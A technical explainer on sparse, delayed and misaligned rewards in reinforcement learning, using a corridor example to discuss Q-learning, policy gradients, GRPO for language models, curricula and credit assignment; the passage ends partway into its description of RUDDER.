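# Sparse, delayed and misaligned rewards in reinforcement learning, and what dense rewards do about them

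## How an agent learns from reward, and three ways the signal can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, robots that walk and grasp, and language models that work through mathematics problems. The reward measures only how well the program did and doesn't show what it should have done instead, whereas in supervised learning a trainer supplies the right answer for every example.

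Learning from reward commonly fails in three ways. The reward may be so rare that the agent hardly ever receives any, it may arrive long after the actions that earned it, or it may encourage something other than the task the designer intended. The usual remedy for rare or delayed reward is dense reward, which is informative reward at every step or nearly every step. It guides the agent's search and helps identify useful actions. But dense reward is harder to design than a single reward for success, and a careless design can teach the wrong behaviour.

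### States, actions and values

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to end, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it.

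Suppose an agent starts in the first of 20 rooms in a row and has to reach the far end. Each room has two doors. The correct door leads to the next room, or from room 20 to the far end, while the wrong one leads outside and ends the episode. The agent can't tell which door is correct by looking at them. The state is the room number, the action is the choice of door, and a successful episode lasts 20 steps.

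The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many methods discount later rewards by a rate γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it encourages the agent to reach rewards quickly. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. Discounting amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only its next reward.

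The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The action value is the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage is the action value minus the state's value, and it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 1 at the far end and nothing before, without discounting, and the agent picks every door by tossing a coin. In room 20 the value is 0.5. The right door has an action value of 1 and so an advantage of +0.5, and the wrong door has an advantage of −0.5. In room 1 the value is 0.5 multiplied by itself 20 times, a little under one in a million. The advantage of the right door is just as small, because an agent that goes on tossing coins will almost certainly pick a wrong door later. Values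 and advantages depend on the policy as well as the room, so for an agent that already knows the other 19 doors, the same choice in room 1 determines whether it gets the reward.

### Learning from the next estimate

Agents rarely know their values in advance and have to estimate them from experience. One way is to wait until an episode ends, note the return that followed each state, and average over many episodes. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal difference learning does not wait. After every step the agent compares its old estimate for the state it has just left with a fresh figure: the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. The fresh figure contains one step of real experience, so the agent moves the old estimate some of the way towards it:

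V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

In this formula, s is the old state, s′ is the new one, r is the reward between them, and η is a step size that sets how far the estimate moves. Bista (2026), in another textbook titled *Reinforcement Learning*, lists the classical foundations of the field as these two methods and dynamic programming, which computes values directly when a complete model of the environment is available. The first pitfall on Bista's list for practitioners is confusing reward with value. In the corridor that gives a reward only at the far end, passing through room 19 earns no reward, but a competent agent should still value being there highly.

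State values alone do not tell an agent which door to take. Q-learning, the best-known temporal difference method, therefore keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and looks ahead to the best action available in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one so that it keeps testing alternatives. The update assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimate next, even if it doesn't. The agent can therefore learn a good policy while following a worse one, or learn from old records of other policies. The estimates converge to the true values of the best policy if they are stored in a table, every action is tried in every state infinitely often, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. They may diverge if a neural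 network replaces the table, as large problems require.

Murphy works through a small example. Three squares lie in a vertical line with an exit at each end. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. All estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the step size is 1. In the first episode, the agent eventually moves from the lowest square into the bottom exit, and only the estimate for that move changes, from 0 to 1. In the second episode, the agent moves down from the middle square, and the estimate for that move becomes 0.9. In the third, the estimate for moving down from the top square becomes 0.81. The estimates fill in backwards from the reward, one square per episode, because each update uses only the reward for that move and the estimates for the next square.

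### Learning from whole episodes

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is now a function with adjustable parameters θ, in practice the weights of a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The simplest such method is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The agent plays one episode to the end. For each action it took, it adds up the discounted reward from that step onwards, Gₜ. Then it shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the action more probable, by an amount proportional to Gₜ:

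θ ← θ + η γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action the agent took at step t, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in θ that raises its logarithm fastest. A bad action in an episode with a high return is reinforced as strongly as the good actions around it. These errors average out over many episodes because good actions occur more often in high-return episodes than bad ones do, but returns vary so much by chance that the averaging can be slow.

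Subtracting a baseline from Gₜ makes the updates less noisy. The baseline can depend on the state but not on the action. It adds no bias because the action probabilities sum to 1, so its contributions to the updates cancel on average. The usual baseline is the value of the state, so the difference estimates the action's advantage. The agent then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than usual for that state, and less likely if it turned out worse. Actor-critic methods learn the policy (the actor) and the value estimate (the critic) together.

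Policy-based and actor-critic methods dominate the current training of language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). They suit language models because a language model is already a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to that text. In the basic setting, the model receives a single reward after the last token, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The critic in actor-critic methods is typically a second network about as large as the language model, so it roughly doubles the time and memory that training takes.

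Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without a critic. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) records, and *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, describes it as the de facto choice for reasoning-oriented training. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations of the group:

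Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage, and training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. Limits on this process keep each update small and the model close to its starting point. If two of eight answers to a problem are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

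*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the core of GRPO from REINFORCE. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, which is an estimate of the prompt's value. It therefore compares whole answers and cannot tell the decisive step within an answer from the filler around it. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, whether all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

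A variant known as Dr GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. A single right answer among eight scores +2.65 with the division and +0.88 without it, so the division magnifies rare successes, and rare failures too. Murphy reports that it can make the updates unstable on very easy or very hard prompts. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that omitting it gives less weight to hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right, which may be valuable to learn from.

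### Four ways to pay for the same walk

All of these methods take the reward as given. Consider four rules for paying an agent in the corridor:

1. Pay 1 for reaching the far end, and nothing else.
2. Pay 1 for each right door, at once.
3. Count the right doors as in rule 2, but pay the total only when the episode ends.
4. Pay 1 for reaching the far end, as in rule 1, plus an amount c for leaving by the wrong door in room 1.

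The undiscounted returns for three possible episodes are as follows.

| Rule | Wrong door in room 1 | Wrong door in room 8 | Reaches the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: far end only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2: each right door at once | 0 | 7, one at a time | 20, one at a time |
| 3: total at the end | 0 | 7, in one sum | 20, in one sum |
| 4: far end, plus early exit | c | 0 | 1 |

Rule 1 is a sparse reward, one that is zero for almost every course of action. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways to choose one door in each room, and only one of them earns a reward, so an agent may search for a very long time before it has a success to learn from. Until then, every estimate in Q-learning's table stays at zero, and REINFORCE multiplies each adjustment by zero.

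Under rule 2, the reward is dense. The agent gets feedback on each door as soon as it goes through it, so it can master room 1 before it ever reaches room 5.

Rule 3 gives the same return as rule 2 for every possible episode, and without discounting each door has the same advantage under both. But under rule 3 the reward is delayed, coming well after most of the actions that earned it. An agent that fails in room 8 receives a single reward of 7 and has to work out that the first seven doors were right and the eighth was wrong. Determining how much each action contributed to the return is called credit assignment. The corridor makes it harder because the 7 arrives immediately after the wrong door, so an agent that credited its latest action would learn to favor that door.

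Sparseness and delay are separate problems, although writers often call any reward that comes only at the end sparse, as Murphy does for language models. A reward given only at the far end is sparse, and it is also delayed because the first right door comes 19 steps before the reward it helped to produce. A total given late is delayed but not sparse, because even an agent that chooses by coin toss receives some reward in half of its episodes.

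Designers often keep the task's own reward and add extra reward to guide learning. This is called reward shaping. The term comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained a pigeon to peck at a spot by feeding it first for turning towards the spot, then for moving closer, and finally only for touching it with its beak. Researchers in robot learning adopted the term in the 1990s. Some shaping rewards, built from a potential function that gives each state a number, leave the best policy unchanged, but an arbitrary extra reward may change it.

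The extra reward in rule 4 makes the signal misaligned, meaning that pursuing it leads the agent away from the intended behaviour. How far depends on c. Without discounting, if c is greater than 1, even an agent that learns perfectly will walk straight out of room 1, because leaving earns more than finishing. If c is 0.5, reaching the far end is still the best policy, but the reward misleads the agent during learning. An agent that begins by tossing coins collects 0.5 in every second episode and the full 1 about once in a million, so nearly all the reward it receives comes from exiting. Discounting lowers the value of c above which exiting is the best policy. At γ = 0.9, the reward at the far end is worth only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, from room 1, so an early exit worth 0.5 is the best policy.

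## Sparse reward: the cost of finding the first success

Rule 1 gives a reward only at the far end of the corridor. An agent that tosses a coin at each of the 20 doors succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, so its first success takes 1,048,576 attempts on average. After a million attempts, it still has a 39% chance of having received no reward. Each extra room doubles the average, which reaches about a billion attempts for 30 rooms and a trillion for 40.

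Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, derive this cost for a chain of the same kind, and their experiments show that a test can easily hide it. They trained a neural network agent that took the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time and a random action otherwise. When they drew the correct action for each state at random, the agent learned nothing, even on the shortest chain. When the same action was correct in every state, it did learn. A network tends to give the same action the highest estimate in every state, and in that version of the chain, repeating one action leads straight to the goal.

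### The worst case, and easier cases with the same reward

An agent that chooses among A actions at each of T steps has Aᵀ possible action sequences. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that when actions have fixed, non-random effects, the agent must in the worst case try about half of these sequences to have an even chance of finding the best policy. Some algorithm can reach that chance on every such task within T × Aᵀ/2 steps (with Aᵀ/2 rounded up), and for every algorithm there is a task that takes almost that many. The proof uses a task in which exactly one sequence earns a reward and failed attempts give no clue to which one. With two actions and 20 steps, the bound is 524,288 attempts, or about 10.5 million steps.

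The corridor is much easier than that lock for an agent with a memory. An agent that remembers and avoids the doors that led outside makes at most 20 mistakes, so it reaches the far end by its 21st attempt. Q-learning behaves this way if its estimates start at 1 instead of 0, a technique called optimistic initial values. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, R-MAX, an algorithm designed to seek out untried actions, needs at most S × A × T steps in a deterministic task with S states. For the corridor that is 800 steps. For the combination lock, the bound is too large to be useful, because each partial sequence of digits is a separate state and S is therefore about as large as Aᵀ.

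The million attempts are therefore a result of undirected search, in which the agent only adds randomness to its current policy. The most common deep reinforcement learning algorithms still explore this way, but they do well on many benchmarks because most tasks are far from the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the effective horizon as a measure of how far a task is from that worst case.

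The cost also depends on what a mistake does. Suppose that a wrong door leads one room back instead of outside, that the wrong door in room 1 leads back into room 1, and that the episode continues until the agent reaches the far end. The reward is the same as before. From room 1, a coin-tossing agent needs two steps on average to get to room 2. From room k it needs 2k steps, because after each slip it has to regain the room it lost. Crossing N rooms therefore takes

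2 × (1 + 2 + … + N) = N(N + 1)

steps on average, which is 420 for 20 rooms. The time grows with the square of the length, where the original corridor's time doubles with every room.

This result holds only if episodes are long and the agent is as likely to move forward as back. A limit of 20 steps per episode would leave no time to recover from a step back, and the chance of success would drop back to 2⁻²⁰. If each room has four doors and three of them lead back, the agent moves back more often than forward, and the average time to succeed is exponential again.

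| What a wrong door does | Right doors | Average steps, 20 rooms | Average steps, 40 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the attempt | 1 in 2 | 2.1 million | 2.2 trillion |
| Leads one room back | 1 in 2 | 420 | 1,640 |
| Leads one room back | 1 in 4 | 10.5 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |

How hard the task is depends on how likely the agent's current behaviour is to reach the reward. The rarity of the reward doesn't determine the difficulty, since all three corridors give a reward only at a single door.

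### Why gradients do not rescue the learner

Policy gradient methods might seem to avoid this problem, since a gradient gives the direction of improvement from wherever the policy happens to be. In the original corridor, let pᵢ be the probability that the agent picks the right door in room i. Its expected return J is the product of all 20 probabilities. If one parameter θᵢ controls each room, with pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵢ)), the gradient for that room is

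∂J/∂θᵢ = J(1 − pᵢ)

For the coin-tossing agent, this is 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005. The gradient points in the right direction, but it is so small that an agent following the exact gradient with a step size of 1 would need roughly 100,000 updates to raise its success rate from one in a million to two in a million.

Real agents do not have the exact gradient, so they estimate it from episodes. Under REINFORCE, failed episodes contribute nothing, so the estimate averages about a million zeros with one large update. With a step size of 1, the first success raises every θᵢ by 0.5, and the chance of reaching the far end goes from one in a million to one in about 13,000. The second success brings it to about one in 1,000. Nearly all the episodes needed for learning therefore come before the first success.

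In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove a bound on the policy gradient for a chain like the one in the table's last row. The chain has H + 2 states, and only the far end gives a reward. Each state has four actions, one leading forward and three leading back. If the policy chooses the forward action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the length of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). At H = 1,000 this is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy's value is at least 125 below the best possible.

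The same limit holds for many higher derivatives, and their number grows roughly in proportion to H/log H. The curvature is therefore also vanishingly small, so it offers little help to optimisation methods that can sometimes use curvature to escape a flat region. These limits apply to exact gradients, and an estimate from sampled episodes will almost always be exactly zero. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it hardly ever visits the states that matter. The result applies only to methods that rely on the gradient. Algorithms with directed exploration solve the same chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length.

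A more recent bound does not depend on the shape of the task. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, tie the length of the gradient to the chance of receiving any reward:

‖∇J‖ ≤ ε R_max κ / (1 − γ)

Here ε is an upper limit on the probability of a positive reward at any step, R_max is the largest possible reward, and κ is an upper limit on the length of ∇ log π, which measures how strongly the log-probability of an action responds to a change in the parameters. The policy gradient is an average of action values multiplied by ∇ log π. Because the probability of reward at each step is at most ε, the average action value cannot exceed ε R_max/(1 − γ), so halving ε halves the upper limit on the gradient. Cho and Tran assume that ε applies to every policy, which is a strong condition, but the bound holds even if it applies only to the policy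 in training.

Experiments agree with the theory, though some of them mix sparse reward with other difficulties. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) uses a combination lock in which nine of the ten actions at each step lead to a dead end, so random play opens a lock of length H with probability 10⁻ᴴ. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, succeeded only at H = 2. However, the lock also gives a small penalty for each correct step, which encourages PPO to choose the dead ends. The paper's maze test avoids this problem by keeping the reward at zero throughout. PPO's gradient was then zero, and the share of the maze it visited barely changed over 10 million steps, while agents with a bonus for novelty kept finding new places.

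### Language models and groups of failed answers

Random search over text would almost never find a correct answer, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens. Language models can learn from a single reward at the end because pretraining has already taught them to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which makes sensible continuations more likely at every step. Small improvements per step multiply. An agent that picks the right door 90% of the time, instead of 50%, reaches the far end of the corridor in 12% of its attempts, and at 99% it does so in 82%.

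The amount of pretraining therefore affects what reinforcement learning can do afterwards. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved early in pretraining. Checkpoints that solved more of the test problems within a fixed number of tries generally also solved more of them after reinforcement learning.

A low success rate is costly for GRPO in particular, because it learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model writes G answers to a problem, and each is right with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

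1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of G = 16 answers and a success probability of p = 0.5, almost every group contains both successes and failures. With p = 0.001, only 1.6% of groups do, so the model generates about 1,000 answers for each group it can learn from.

| Success rate p | Mixed groups of 16 | Answers written per mixed group | Information per answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,008 | 0.011 |
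| 0.01 | 14.9% | 108 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 20 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 16 | 1 |

Very easy problems are as wasteful as very hard ones, since the formula gives the same result for p = 0.999 as for p = 0.001. Larger groups help only in proportion to their size. At p = 0.001, a group needs 693 answers to have a 50% chance of containing a success.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt in a group fails, the problems the model most needs to learn from contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

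The last column of the table shows the same difficulty in terms of information. A pass/fail result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.011 at p = 0.001. Most of the results at p = 0.001 are failures, and a failure that was 99.9% certain in advance carries almost no information. The rare success carries about 10 bits. For the coin-tossing agent in the corridor, the average is 0.00002 bits per attempt. It takes 20 bits to specify the right doors, so an agent that learns from the reward alone needs about a million attempts, which matches the direct calculation.

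### Does training solve problems that the base model never solves?

If a model learns nothing from the problems it always fails, reinforcement learning should make it more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve and leave the others unsolved. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. They usually measure it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only once in a few hundred tries.

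Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

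A model can get better on average and still solve fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training makes it favour the kind of answer that works on the first problem, which raises that rate to 95% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on answers it already favoured.

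*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also finds that the current recipe mostly preserves the range of problems the base model can solve, in mathematics and in other reasoning tasks. Cai and colleagues found that pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points after ordinary GRPO training, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a theoretical paper on the base model as a barrier, cites work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model did as well as reinforcement learning or better.

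One objection to pass@k is that a model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and on that measure reinforcement learning helps at every k. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand. Among the GSM8K problems (school-level word problems) that the models rarely solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were five of six and four of six. These samples are too small to be conclusive. The programming results are better evidence against the objection, because the base models caught up there too, and a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Lucky guessing may explain some of the gap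 in mathematics, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). *RL Grokking Recipe* turned Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game, into programming problems with a newly invented syntax, so that no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem, but solved them all after reinforcement learning.

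However, training stalled when the model received only pass/fail reward from the start, as the calculation for all-failed groups predicts. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the model for the fraction of tests its program passed, which is a denser reward because it credits partial success. This reward stopped helping after about 100 training steps, when the model still almost never passed every test. They then switched to pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each training step used 768 answers, so even a success rate of one in a thousand would have produced at least one success in about half of the steps. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what its base version could do, provided that something other than pass/fail reward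 produces the first successes.

Two further results are positive but less conclusive. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for and combine information over many steps. The trained agent solved more problems in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen, and it solved some training prompts on which the base model had failed all sixteen times. But sixteen failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail sixteen times in a row 44% of the time.

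*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled far more answers, 4,096 per problem on AIME 2025. Its method maximises the logarithm of the success rate p instead of p itself. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the method gives far more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. The trained model solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model solved, and three that neither did. Three problems are few, but the comparison suggests that some of the narrowing comes from GRPO's objective and is not inevitable in reinforcement learning.

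*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly, leaving room to improve, and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because pretraining data contains many similar problems, but the Manufactoria puzzles clearly do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, which also fits this account.

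This explanation seems the most plausible. Ordinary pass/fail training on familiar kinds of problem mostly sharpens what the model can already do, and larger gains need problems that it can solve occasionally. The dispute is also partly about wording, because a language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so "never solves" always means "did not solve in k attempts". Most of these experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is still unclear how far longer training of larger models can go.

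### Raising the chance of success without changing the reward

When p is too small, one solution is to keep the reward and change the problems, most simply by starting with easier ones. An agent that practises on a five-room corridor succeeds once in 32 attempts, and what it learns there still applies in longer corridors.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied a task on which the base model never produced a correct answer, so training did not change its parameters. Adding problems the model could sometimes solve was enough to start it learning, and the skills it gained carried over to the harder problems it had failed. This works only if the easier problems use the same skills as the harder ones. The added problems also have to get harder as the model improves, or every answer in a group will soon be correct.

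Cai and colleagues use the model's results to choose the problems. They sample up to 256 answers per problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success. They pick a range that is hard but still contains enough solvable problems to produce mixed groups. Before each round of reinforcement learning, they train the model directly on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that it can barely solve and ten that are slightly too hard for it. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base model's. Some of this gain may come from the teacher rather than the order of the problems. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k well above the base model's, while reinforcement learning did not.

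Another method, the reverse curriculum, keeps the task and reward the same but changes where the agent starts. If the corridor agent starts in room 20, it needs two attempts on average to find the right door. Once it has learned that door, it starts in room 19, where it again needs about two attempts, and so on back to room 1. The whole corridor then takes about 40 attempts instead of a million. The 2019 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues supports the idea in general terms. It shows that how long gradient ascent takes depends on how well the starting states cover the states that the best policy visits. When every episode starts at the near end of the chain, the analysis gives no useful bound on that time, but when starting points are spread along the chain, the bound is polynomial.

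A language model can start near the goal if its prompt includes part of a solution as a hint. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps of reasoning and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It solves the whole problem about 0.08% of the time, and only 1.3% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures (mixed groups). If the prompt contains the first 10 steps, the success rate rises to 2.8% and 37% of groups are mixed. With the first 15 steps, the success rate is 17% and 95% of groups are mixed. The trainer then shortens the hint as the model improves, because otherwise the model would practise only the last steps and still fail when it had to start on its own.

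*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a reverse curriculum to language model agents. The method starts the agent near the end of a successful record of each training task, then moves the start back when the agent succeeds reliably from there. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 90.1% of tasks, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded on 80.2%, compared with 56.8%. The method also divides the credit between the earlier and later parts of each attempt, so the starting points don't account for all of the gain. An earlier reverse curriculum reached 83% on ALFWorld and 61% on WebShop, so changing the starting point alone probably accounts for a smaller gain.

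The method requires a successful example of every training task and an environment that can restart partway through a task. An agent that has practised only along a known solution has little experience of the states it enters after a mistake, so Du and colleagues add a second stage. In this stage the agent starts from the beginning, explores on its own, and trains on completing the task from wherever it ends up.

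## Delayed reward: working out which actions earned it

In the corridor, rule 2 gives a reward for each right door as the agent opens it, and rule 3 gives the same total at the end of the episode. Because the totals are equal for every episode, the two rules have the same best policy and the same advantages. For example, an agent that chooses doors by coin toss and has reached room 8 will open about one more right door on average before it fails. Under rule 2, the right door there has an action value of about 2 and the wrong door has 0. Under rule 3, the values are about 9 and 7, because they include the reward of 7 for the earlier doors, which the agent has not yet received. The advantages are +1 and −1 under both rules.

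Delay therefore hides information without changing the task, but only when rewards are not discounted. At γ = 0.9 under rule 3, the full reward of 20 is worth 2.7 from room 1, while taking the wrong door in room 10 brings a reward of 9 sooner and is worth 3.5. The best policy under rule 3 is then to leave halfway, while under rule 2 it is still to continue to the end. At γ = 0.99, reaching the far end is best under both rules. Much of the theory of delayed reward assumes γ = 1, which avoids this problem.

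### One room back per pass

Suppose a guide leads the agent through all the right doors, so every pass earns 20 at the end, and the agent makes one-step updates with a step size of 1. The reward moves back one room per pass, as in Murphy's example with three squares, so it reaches room 1 on pass 20. Under rule 2, every room receives its own reward on the first pass.

Practical step sizes are much smaller than 1, since a step size of 1 discards everything the agent has learned before. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) show in *RUDDER* that, with reward R and step size η, the first change to the value of a state i steps before the last one is η^(i+1) R. At η = 0.1, the first change to the value of room 1 is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. They conclude that the number of updates one-step methods need grows exponentially with the delay.

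Whether that conclusion holds in the corridor depends on the step size. If η stays at 0.1, the later updates are much larger than the first, and the estimate for room 1 reaches half its final value after just under 200 passes and 98% of it after 300. The number of passes grows in proportion to the delay, roughly as T/η. If the step size is 1/n on the nth pass, each estimate is the average of all its past targets, so the zeros from the early passes always count as much as later targets. Each extra room multiplies the number of passes by about 2.7, and the estimate for room 1 takes about 200 million passes to reach half its final value. This step size still satisfies the usual conditions for convergence. An agent that takes many different paths can be slower with either step size, because reward moves back only through states it revisits.

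Without a guide, the agent at first favours wrong doors because it receives the delayed total right after choosing one. In room 2, the estimate for the right door stays at 0 until the agent has earned something in a later room and then passed through room 2 again.

### The noise of the other choices

An agent can judge each action directly by the return of the whole episode, instead of slowly passing reward information back one step at a time. These estimates are noisy because the return also depends on every other choice the agent made.

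To see how much, change the corridor so that every door leads to the next room. A right door is worth 1, a wrong door is worth 0, and the total arrives after the last of T rooms. The choices are now independent, and a coin-tossing agent earns T/2 on average. To judge one door, the agent compares the average total of the attempts in which it chose that door with the average of the others. The true difference is 1. The remaining T − 1 doors add a variance of (T − 1)/4 to each total, so after n attempts, about half of them with each door, the standard error of the difference is

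√((T − 1)/n)

For the difference to be two standard errors, the agent needs n = 4(T − 1) attempts: 76 for 20 rooms, 396 for 100 and 3,996 for 1,000. The number grows linearly with T. Even then, the agent has about a 2% chance of misjudging any given room. If the reward for each door arrived immediately, a single attempt would be enough for any T.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues analyze the same noise for tasks in general. The variance of the return after an action has three parts: the variance of the immediate reward, the variance due to which state and action come next, and the average variance of the return from that point on. A one-step update leaves out the last part because it replaces the rest of the episode with a fixed estimate. The update is biased while that estimate is wrong, which may be for a long time. A whole-episode return avoids this bias but includes all of the variance. If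 the reward at the end is random, its variance enters the estimate of every state that can lead to it, and the number of such states can grow exponentially with the delay.

Some of this noise is avoidable even when the agent sees only totals. In the corridor with independent doors, each attempt gives an equation relating the total to the values of the chosen doors. With 20 rooms there are 21 unknowns, one for the difference between the doors in each room and one constant, so 21 suitably varied attempts are enough to find them all exactly. Comparing averages takes more attempts because it treats the other 19 choices as noise, even though the agent knows what they were.

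### Multi-step returns and baselines

Multi-step returns are a compromise between one-step updates and whole episodes. The agent adds up the next n rewards and then uses its estimate for the state it has reached:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 5 and a step size of 1, the reward crosses the 20 rooms in four passes instead of 20, but each update contains the noise of five steps. TD(λ) averages the returns for all n, weighting the n-step return in proportion to λⁿ⁻¹. It is the same as the one-step method at λ = 0 and uses whole episodes at λ = 1. An action k steps before a reward receives a share (γλ)ᵏ of the correction. With no discounting (γ = 1) and λ = 0.9, that share is 14% at 19 steps and 0.003% at 100. Raising λ to 0.99 increases the share at 100 steps to 37%, but also makes the updates much noisier.

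Baselines reduce the noise directly. Suppose REINFORCE trains the coin-tossing agent on the 20 independent doors. Each door's update is proportional to the total reward, which is around 10, although that door contributes at most 1. Subtracting a constant baseline of 10 from the total cuts the variance of the updates by a factor of 22. With a baseline, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to T rather than to the square of T.

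A baseline that depends on the state can do better if the state includes the score so far. Subtracting it removes what the earlier doors contributed and leaves only the noise from later doors. Early actions are still the hardest to judge, because the first door has 19 doors after it and the last has none. The agent also has to learn this baseline from the same delayed reward, either through the slow relay or from noisy averages.

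### Paying for changes in the predicted return

RUDDER, short for return decomposition for delayed rewards, replaces the delayed reward with one that arrives at every step. A neural network learns to predict the final return from the part of the episode seen so far. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is

r̃ₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

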